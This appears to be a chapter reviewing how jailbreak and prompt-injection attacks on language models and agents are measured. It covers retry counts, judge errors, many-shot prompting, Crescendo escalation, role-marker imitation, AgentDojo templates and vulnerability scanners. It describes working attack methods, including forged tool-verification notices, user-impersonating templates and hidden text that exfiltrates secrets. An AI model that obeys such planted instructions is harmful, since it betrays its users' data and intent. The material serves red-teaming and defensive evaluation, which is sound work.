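Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang's team, which introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that changes the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, but not the request. The team reported a success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. Huang's team concluded that their method was more effective.

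For each request, Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. GCG spent 500 steps improving its string, but the team drew one response at the end. Generation Exploitation's 89% therefore estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates the chance that a single response does. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

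Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a fairer test on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses per request from each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% at nearly every setting, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but moved many others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough over 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

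This shows that the original comparison couldn't settle which attack is better, not that GCG is the better one. It also suggests that any new jailbreak should beat the baseline of sending the plain request repeatedly. At a very high temperature, sending each of Chu's 160 requests unmodified 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 model succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study scored 88%, although with a different judge.

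The number of tries can change the ranking of attacks as well as their success rates. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack on one try against GPT-4.1 mini, but overtook it by 15 tries. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, an older open model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and a science-fiction template scored 32%. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request and the template had one. When each was limited to five responses per request, the template scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. That change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

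The same mismatch affects anyone choosing between commercial models. In a June 2026 comparison of developers' safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use and showed how some rose with more attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind of use, and Google published none.

A shared benchmark makes success rates easier to compare, but the number of attempts must also match. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which is ten times as often. Comparing that 20.0% with Opus 5's single-attempt rate would make the difference look a hundredfold.

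None of this stops red-teaming from finding weaknesses, because one confirmed undeserved "yes" shows that the screener can produce one. Comparing the same screener before and after a fix is also fairly safe if the tester changes nothing else and checks that the judge works equally well on both versions.

### Judge errors

The simplest judge counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues compared this rule with a trained classifier and with a language model that scored responses against written criteria. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% under the phrase rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 were only the request translated back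 into English.

The classifier was stricter on the science-fiction template, though, recording no successes where the language model recorded a 37.3% success rate. Without human labels for each response, the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate overall.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests automated judges against human labels. Its dataset contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts, excluding any with an obvious refusal phrase. A response was labelled a success only if it answered the original question completely. The paper's figures imply that 73 of the 330 were successes, a true rate of 22%. One of the eight existing judging methods tested marked about 305 as successes, a rate of 92%. Another marked none, and was still right 78% of the time because most of the responses were failures. The most accurate of the eight reached 81%, so accuracy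 alone is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a success. Huang and colleagues' own judge scored 97%, but they also designed the criterion and the dataset.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an even larger check, with 6,642 human labels. Four widely used judges did little better than chance on responses from models under attack. This probably overstates how badly judges do in ordinary testing, because the sample included only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most clear refusals, and those are easy to judge.

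The researchers' more worrying finding is that repeated tries can inflate an attack's success rate by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 altered copies of a request. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, 100 failed tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones that the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several apparent successes per request before concluding that an attack works.

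Using the same judge for two systems doesn't make the comparison fair either. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures on one system, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the other are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The first system looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

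A language model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) had a judge assess each jailbreak ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts agreed. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0. The paper tested only ten requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Repeating the assessment makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

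### Refusals, malformed answers and harmless answers

A probe can fail in several ways, and a tester should record them separately. If the screener replies that it won't follow instructions in a résumé, it has refused. If it starts to comply but returns half a word or broken formatting, the answer is malformed. A retry may work, and the malformed answer is already off-design behaviour because it leaves the company's program without a usable verdict. If the screener explains what a teapot is, it has given a harmless answer that neither refuses the request nor carries it out.

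Counting the harmless answer as a success exaggerates the danger, as with the responses that only translated the request. Counting it as a refusal exaggerates the safety, because the model didn't resist anything. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates the two by writing the success rate as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{not refused}) \times \Pr(\text{convincing and specific} \mid \text{not refused})$$

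The factors can move in opposite directions. The attacks in that study made refusals rarer but also made the answers less coherent and specific, so the success rate could fall even as the model refused less often. Agreement among the study's three judges was still poor, between 0.21 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) shows how much detail finer categories can add to a success rate. In 14,560 runs of an agent, one judge counted 5.6% as full successes and 2.0% as partial ones. The agent refused explicitly in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but had no effect that met the criteria, so only the model's behaviour, not a filter, prevented the attack. A second judge counted 5.3% as full successes and 7.3% as partial ones, so the two disagreed almost entirely about partial successes.

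Researchers who test agents set very different thresholds for success. Suppose a payload tells the screener to email an invitation, and the screener emails the right person with slightly different wording. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives 0.4 points for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 more for correct details, and counts only a total above 0.99 as a success. If the wording matched the target about 80%, the total would be about 0.95 and the attack would fail. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tells its judge to accept any step towards the attacker's goal, so the same email would count as a success. *AttackEval* (2026) counts a probe as successful if it gets past a defensive filter, whether or not the model then acts on it.

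A tester usually can't know which threshold a later reader will need, so it is worth saving every response and the settings that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their Llama 2 comparison because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

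## Experiments that vary the conversation around a request

A tester who wants to know why a probe worked has to change one thing at a time. Suppose the résumé screener ignores a request to print "teapot" in a two-page file but reliably follows the same request at the end of a two-hundred-page file. If the wording, model and settings are the same, the extra pages must have made the difference. Researchers have run similar experiments on context length, the messages before a request, and text that imitates the model's role markers. The best-known ones date from 2024, and newer work has changed what their results seem to show.

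### Filling the context with examples

Language models copy patterns. If a prompt contains twenty English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English sentence, the model will usually translate that sentence into French without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights and lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

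Many-shot prompting uses the same tendency to cause behaviour the designers did not intend. The tester fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the tester wants, then adds the real request. A harmless version for the screener would be a few hundred invented résumés, each followed by "teapot", and then a last résumé with nothing after it.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They generated the exchanges with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, shuffled them, and sent them together with the target question. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect on requests for violent or deceptive content, while 256 worked consistently. The method needed direct access to the model, or an application that lets visitors supply the conversation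 history, because ChatGPT and Claude's website didn't accept invented exchanges.

The effect followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the target questions. Because of the minus sign, a smaller value means a likelier answer. $C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is when there are few examples, $\alpha$ is how quickly it becomes likelier as examples are added, and $K$ is the floor that the value cannot go below, however many examples there are.

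In an invented case with a single yes/no question, $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the model gives the bad answer about once in 22,000 tries with one example. The probability rises to about 1% with five examples, 14% with 25, 37% with 100 and 61% with 400. A tester who stops at five examples could easily conclude that the model is safe.

Anil and colleagues found similar curves on six harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, and suggest that many-shot prompting works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. This is a hypothesis, since curves can look alike for different reasons. If it is right, a defence that stops a model from learning bad behaviour from examples may also make it worse at learning good behaviour from them. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher $\alpha$, meaning they learned the bad behaviour from fewer examples.

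Translating the examples or relabelling the speakers changed the starting level of the curve but not its slope. The topic of the examples mattered more. The method failed when the target question was about deception and every example was about discrimination, but when the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with examples about deception.

Ordinary safety training and training on many-shot prompts of up to ten examples both raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same. In the invented case, doubling $C$ means the tester needs 400 examples to reach the 37% that 100 examples used to give. This helps if the context window is short, but otherwise it only makes the attack longer. Putting a warning before and after the prompt worked much better, cutting the success rate of a 205-example prompt from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only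 to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, and in other work warnings have often failed once an attacker adapts to them.

### What newer work says about length

These five models are now old, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, a 2025 replication, found the same power law on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It is now less clear what role the examples play.

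Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effect of the number of examples from the effect of context length. They filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges and tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on 50 clearly harmful requests. The success rate depended mainly on context length and hardly on the number of exchanges. Harmless exchanges worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless placeholder text also worked as well as the harmful exchanges or better.

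In-context learning can't explain that result, because placeholder text contains no compliant assistant to copy. A long context may weaken the effect of safety training. But the placeholder text wasn't the only cause, because each prompt also opened with an instruction to play a secret role. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length.

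The success rate peaked at roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. *PANDAS* (2025) also reports that more examples did not always help on open models released after the 2024 experiments, and suggests that developers may have trained some of these models against many-shot prompts of a particular length.

This is more consistent with the power law than it seems, because Anil and colleagues fitted the probability of one particular answer, while Kim and colleagues counted the responses that a judge called harmful. An answer can become steadily more likely while the model still refuses nearly every time. A tester should therefore try several lengths and compare the examples with the same amount of harmless filler, to see whether the examples have any effect beyond that of added text.

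### Escalating over several messages

The conversation can also lead up to the request gradually. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced one such method, called Crescendo. The tester opens with a general question related to the topic, then asks for slightly more in each message, building on the model's replies instead of stating the request.

Russinovich and colleagues tested which messages mattered in a short conversation that ended with Llama 2 70B writing a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general, the second asked about one particular word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". They left messages out and estimated how likely the model was to comply with the last one.

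| Messages sent | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, with the third naming the word | Under 1% |

The first message asks for nothing objectionable, but without it the rest mostly fails. Naming the word instead of saying "it" also makes the attempt fail, even though the model has just written a history of that word. The estimate is crude because it only compares the chances that the reply begins with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot". It also covers only one conversation and one model. Still, the design is good because each row changes only one part.

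It also shows why a filter that checks one message at a time can miss an escalation. The model's reply to message $t$ is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $q_t$ is the message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything said before it. A single-message filter sees only $q_t$. If a user has been discussing teapots, "write a paragraph using it" is an innocent request, and the filter has to give the same verdict when the user has been discussing something else. It can block both or allow both. A filter on the model's replies has a better chance, and one did catch some of the manual attempts on Google's Gemini service. But it can't easily recognise misinformation, for example, which may look like any other article.

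Earlier messages also seem to change how a model represents a request internally. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compared a model's internal activity on the last message of a Crescendo attack with and without the earlier messages. Including them moved the activity towards the region associated with harmless conversations. Circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers, did not stop Crescendo, which suggests that the defence had learned to recognise harmful requests made in a single message.

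Russinovich and colleagues also automated the method by having GPT-4 write each message after reading the previous reply. If the target refused, the tool deleted that message from the history and tried another. Over ten runs on each of 50 harmful tasks, the average success rate was 56% against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro, compared with 37% and 35% for many-shot prompting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to many-shot prompting because the researchers used only 100 examples and took them from a public collection.

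Two defences that wrapped each user message in a reminder to behave responsibly reduced attack success on the harder tasks but made little difference on others, such as election misinformation. Allowing more messages and retries partly restored attack success.

### One message or several, on newer models

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are more than two years old. In most newer comparisons, conversations are more dangerous than single messages, but the comparisons differ a lot in how well they isolate the reason. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% for single messages and 86% over five turns, but the attacker revised its approach after every reply, so the second figure also includes the effect of four extra attempts and four rounds of feedback. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) gave three models the same objective either in one query or spread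 across a simulated conversation, and all three produced more harmful answers in the conversation. This comparison is cleaner, although the wording still changed with the number of messages.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, kept the objective fixed as the conversation continued. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B on two objectives, one about medical advice and one about weapons, with a second copy of the same model playing a persistent user. A classifier labeled 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and objective. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

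The classifier judged the simulated user's messages to be safer, on the whole, as the conversations went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history itself matters, including the model's earlier concessions, and that the decline wasn't simply due to the user becoming more aggressive. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a classifier can mistake an indirect follow-up for a harmless question. With only two objectives and one judge, the exact rates don't mean much, but the decline is large enough that a safety test that stops after the first reply is hard to defend.

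In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on 159 harmful requests to find which parts make an attack succeed. Part of the reported success came from generous test conditions. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack succeeded on 81% of requests with its own judge and original budget, but on only 11% when the researchers limited every method to ten exchanges per request and required three judges to agree. Crescendo fell only from 24% to 18%, making it the stronger of the two under the stricter conditions.

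They then swapped single parts of Crescendo for parts of the other methods. Changing how the attacker writes the next message made the most difference, and in the two best methods the attacker wrote each message after reading the model's last reply. A combination of the two succeeded for 99% of requests on Ministral 3 8B, 64% on Gemini 3 Pro and 39% on GPT-5. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded for 25%, compared with 31% for the original Crescendo.

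None of the three defences in the same study helped much. With a guardrail that follows the whole dialogue instead of checking each message separately, the combined attack still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 89% without it. Training looks more promising. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), automated Crescendo produced harmful responses 52.5% of the time from the original models, 32.5% and 22.5% after two existing kinds of safety training, and 15% after the paper's own method, which got models to refuse when the conversation began to turn harmful.

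The best evidence on current models comes from a September 2026 experiment. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected messages that people had written to trick a payment agent in a public contest, and replayed them in a simulated bank against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each attack ran once with only its final message and once with the full sequence. An attack succeeded if money went to a recipient that the agent's rules did not permit, so counting successes required no judge.

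In settings where the rules allowed payments only to listed recipients, final messages alone caused 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs. Full sequences caused 130 in 37,518, a rate nearly 14 times as high. But 111 of the 130 came from eight sessions that used the same trick, a forged notice that a tool had already verified the recipient. Without that trick, full sequences caused 19 forbidden payments and final messages alone caused 9. Most of the effect came from one kind of message, so the average alone is poor evidence that longer conversations are generally dangerous to these agents.

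This probably understates what a live attacker could do. The messages were fixed, while the strongest methods in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark adapt to the model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues had already found that Crescendo conversations copied from one model usually worked on another, but less well than ones written for that model.

### Text that imitates role markers

The forged notice worked by making a user's text look like a tool's. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested a related weakness in agents. The instruction hierarchy depends on models respecting the markers that label each message's role. The researchers planted instructions in tool results and compared plain wording with text resembling the model's own markers, using two standard tests of agent hijacking, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

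They also varied whether the planted text contained only the instruction or an invented conversation leading up to it. The table gives average success rates on six open models, including Qwen 3, GPT-oss and Llama 4.

| Planted text | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, with marker-like text | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, with marker-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |
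| Invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.3% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

Marker-like text raised the average in every comparison. The invented conversation in plain text halved the success rate on InjecAgent but nearly quadrupled it on the other benchmark, so testing only on InjecAgent would have suggested that invented conversations aren't worth using.

The effect also varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok 2. Chang and colleagues think Grok 2's increase was small because its markers separate the roles less distinctly, so imitating them gives the planted text less authority. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

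Most of the defences worked poorly. Chang and colleagues tried marking off the tool's data, warning the model about injections and repeating the user's instruction. On the two models they tested, marker-like attacks still succeeded more often against these defences than plain attacks did against none. Dedicated detectors cut the success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged something, which often stopped the agent from finishing the user's task. Removing exact copies of the markers was not enough, since text that only resembled them still raised the success rate. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds.

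A role label is therefore useful in an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text, but it can't be the only protection. The developer of the résumé screener should prevent anything in an uploaded file from passing for a real marker. Some files should still be expected to influence the model, so what the model can do after reading a file matters more than how the prompt labels the file.

### From one factor to a whole application

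An experiment that changes one factor can show that the factor matters in that set-up, but not how much it matters in an application that feeds text to its model differently. A job applicant who submits one file and never sees a reply can't escalate gradually, though a recruiter with a chat box could. Many-shot prompting depends on whether the program passes a very long file to the model or cuts it off after a few pages.

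Software outside the model can also change the outcome without changing the model's behaviour. Uchibeke ran the same attacks with and without a program that blocked payments to anyone not on a list of permitted recipients. In 68,970 matched pairs of runs, the models attempted payments about equally often in both conditions, but the number of forbidden payments that went through fell from 105 to zero with the program. Uchibeke's company makes the program, and the payments were simulated. The result is still plausible, because the program decides by checking the recipient, and nothing said in the conversation can make it approve a forbidden one.

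That approach works only when a rule can detect the bad outcome. A similar check could stop the screener from emailing anyone who isn't on a list of approved candidates, but not from giving an undeserved "yes", because "yes" is one of the screener's two permitted answers.

Uchibeke's data also don't show whether an application's set-up affects payment requests more than its model does, because each setting had its own instructions and its own collection of attacks. The share of runs in which a model requested a payment ranged from 0.1% to 79.4% across settings, but only from 71% to 84% across the 14 models in the setting with the most requests. That setting's instructions were to process properly documented payments, so many of the requests may have been legitimate. Measuring how much each part contributed would require running the same attacks against every setting.

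## Fixed template libraries and benchmarks

In a static test, the tester chooses the probes before seeing how the target behaves, so every target gets the same ones. This makes static tests useful for comparing two models, two system prompts or two versions of an application. They are also easy to repeat, because a program can send the probes and record the answers.

### Crossing templates with payloads

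The tester crosses a list of templates with a list of payloads, as in the earlier invented test of the résumé screener. With six templates instead of two, the same four payloads and five tries for each combination, the total is:

$$6 \text{ templates} \times 4 \text{ payloads} \times 5 \text{ tries} = 120 \text{ runs}$$

Testing both PDF and Word files doubles this to 240. One more template adds 20 runs for each file type.

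Testing every template with every payload makes failures easier to interpret. If one template fails with all four payloads, the template is probably weak or the model recognises it. If one payload fails in all six templates, the screener probably resists that request or can't carry it out.

But these 120 runs provide less evidence than 120 independent runs would, because they come from only six templates. If none of $n$ independent runs succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), which is 2.5% for 120 runs. That bound doesn't apply here. If the provider has already trained the model against all six templates, running each one twenty times adds little evidence.

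### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used static tests of agents. It has four simulated workplaces, each with tools and invented data such as emails or bank transactions. It pairs every user task (a legitimate request) with every injected task in the same workplace.

| Workplace | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs | Example of a user task | Example of an injected task |
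|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book a well-rated, cheap hotel | Book the most expensive hotel |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill | Send money to the attacker |

Running all 629 pairs with one template on GPT-4o cost about $35. Testers can also use fewer pairs and more templates. *Render Before Reading* (2026), for example, crosses 130 pairs with seven templates, which gives 910 trials for each model and delivery method.

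The planted text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo also lists the tool calls each user task requires, so an attack can use the places the agent will read while doing that task.

After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated workplace. If the injected task was to send money, for instance, it checks whether the transfer happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report three scores: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate.

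An attack success rate can mislead without a usefulness score, because a model that struggles with its tools will also struggle to carry out the attacker's task. Of the ten models tested, Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, about 1%, but it completed only 25% of user tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks, and attacks succeeded in 47.7% of pairs. A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. One detector stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 50% to 21%.

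Debenedetti and colleagues compared four templates on GPT-4o. The first presents the payload as an item on a to-do list. The second tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and the third does the same more forcefully. The fourth imitates a message from the user, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do the injected task before returning to the original one. The first three succeeded 4% to 6% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 47.7% of the time. The rate rose to about 58% when they counted a pair of original and injected tasks as a success if any of the four templates worked.

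The fourth template has slots for the names of the user and the model. Using the correct names instead of generic words raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%. The wrong user name lowered it to 23.2%, and the wrong model name lowered it to 23.7%. A tester who reuses another model's template without changing the name could therefore record about half the true rate.

"AgentDojo" also no longer refers to a single test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts more than 900 pairs. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, an adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, has 14 injected tasks in the office workplace instead of six, and its four basic workplaces contain 944 pairs. With the template that imitates the user, it reports an attack success rate of 31.4% against GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% for the same release in the original. The rates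 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are much closer, at 8.5% and 7.3%. The adaptation also runs the agent with different software, so either that or the added tasks could explain the lower rate for GPT-4o.

### Screening the templates

Template libraries tend to grow by copying. If a tester adds twenty rewordings of an order to ignore earlier instructions, that one idea counts twenty times in the average. Some templates rely on text that no real attacker could plant, or have goals too vague for testers to tell whether the attack worked.

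Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, screened for these problems when they built StakeBench, which tests agents that shop on a simulated website. Each template had to meet three criteria:

- Realism: the text could plausibly appear where the template puts it. Attackers can write reviews, set ratings and edit a seller's product details, but can't alter the system prompt or the site's code.
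- Non-redundancy: each template represents a meaningfully different attack.
- Evaluability: the agent's actions and the final state of the shop show clearly whether the attack worked.

By these criteria, a template that impersonates the company's system administrator might fail on realism if it depends on a message that no applicant could send to the résumé screener. A template that asks the screener to be "less strict" would fail because no single answer shows that it worked.

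Wang and colleagues tried candidate templates on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote them with help from a language model, and discarded a large fraction, keeping 22. They tested the final set on two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to avoid choosing templates that happened to suit the models under test. They paired each template with each of 12 product categories to get 264 cases, then ran each case three times on four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 runs in all.

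The 13 templates that plant text in the shop succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. These templates had been screened in trial runs, which may have favoured wording that worked reliably. The rates are therefore better evidence about an attacker who has taken some care, and 42% is not an estimate of the chance that an arbitrary malicious review hijacks the agent.

StakeBench also records whether the attack disrupts the user's own task. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the shopping task in only about 19%. A developer who checks only that the agent still completes purchases would miss many of these attacks.

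The judge here was a language model, which agreed with human labels on attack success 91% of the time. Code checks like AgentDojo's avoid the language model's judging errors but require a rule for every task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, found language models too unreliable for judging their agent's actions and wrote rules instead. Two blinded reviews of 100 random cases agreed on 97% of the verdicts. The researchers also developed their templates on a few cases that they excluded from the benchmark, for much the same reason that Wang and colleagues used different models for their trial runs.

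### Old templates on newer models

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger library. The test agent could read web pages and search a company's internal documents, which contained a secret about a fictional project. When a user asked for a summary of a blog post, the agent also read white-on-white text telling it to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server. An attack succeeded if the server received a request containing the secret.

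The researchers used 89 templates in 12 versions each, including the unchanged original, a shorter version, a Hindi translation, a Base64 encoding and a version with invisible characters inserted. They sent each of the resulting 1,068 probes once to each of 28 models.

The 20 best templates succeeded in 5% to 15% of all runs, and the unmodified versions worked on up to 30% of the models. Several of these templates use techniques that were public since at least 2023, so a published attack can keep working for two years or more on models that people still use.

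These averages are a poor guide to a typical model, because three models account for about 62% of all successes. Their success rates were 72.4% for Grok 4, 29.1% for Mercury and 28.3% for the largest Qwen 3 model. Fifteen of the 28 models had rates below 2%, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Nano, resisted every probe. Every provider had access to the public templates, so the models probably differ because some providers did more to defend against them. Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's results to its training on the instruction hierarchy. They found no clear relation between a model's size and how often probes succeeded against it.

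The results also suggest that known weaknesses can reopen. Grok 3 Mini scored 4.5%, far below Grok 4. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.0%, while the two Llama 4 models scored 10.1% and 14.8%. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 5.2%, and both Qwen 3 models scored higher. Anthropic's rates fell, from 6.0% for Claude 3 Haiku to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models in these comparisons also differ in size and purpose, so newer training may not have caused the increases. Running the same library on successive releases of one model would better measure how quickly weaknesses close. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the same templates still work on the latest ones.

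Changing a template usually made it less effective. The unmodified versions had the highest success rate, above 12%, closely followed by versions with terminal formatting codes added at the start. The other versions increased the total number of successes but lowered the average rate, so a tester who adds altered copies to a library can make an application look safer. Base64 encoding, which worked on GPT-4 in 2023, no longer helped. Rall and colleagues infer that models now detect it, but the models may not have decoded the text.

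### Scanners and official guidance

Practitioners often use packaged libraries, known as scanners. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT and promptfoo among the most widely adopted. NVIDIA's garak is a command-line program that sends collections of probes to a model and uses "detectors" to judge the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for assembling custom attacks, and Rall and colleagues used it to generate their 12 versions. With promptfoo, the tester describes the target and the tests in a configuration file, so the same tests are easy to rerun after each change.

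Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models. They did not test promptfoo. They labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to see how often the scanners' own judges were wrong. The table shows their results for jailbreak probes on GPT-4o.

| Scanner | Probes | Reported success rate | Margin of error from the judge |
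|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3 points |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9 points |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1 points |

The same model looks about seven times as vulnerable in one scanner as in another. The judges' errors are too small to explain this gap, so most of it must come from differences in the probes and in what each scanner counts as a success. A developer who switches scanners can't compare the new score with the old one.

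In the worst case, a scanner misjudged 37% of attacks. One garak rule matched only a particular label followed by a colon, so it missed a successful attack in which the model left out the colon. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable but also made mistakes.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of garak, in which 82% of the built-in judges use fixed rules. The study ran 25 attack categories on three models and had both garak's judges and a language model judge the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories. In those categories, garak's judges were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%. In the worst category, where probes try to get the model to support false claims, garak's judge was right only 2% of the time.

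In this comparison, the labels of a third model, GPT-5.2, counted as the correct answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with one human labeller on 93% of 200 responses, so the accuracy figures are approximate. The figures also leave out the three categories on which the judges agreed, so garak's accuracy across all 25 categories is probably higher than 72%.

The rules did better than the language model in four categories, so replacing every rule was not the best option. Replacing the few weakest judges raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly. Both studies come from Fujitsu Research and share several authors. They are independent of the companies that make the scanners but not of each other, so a comparison from another group would be useful.

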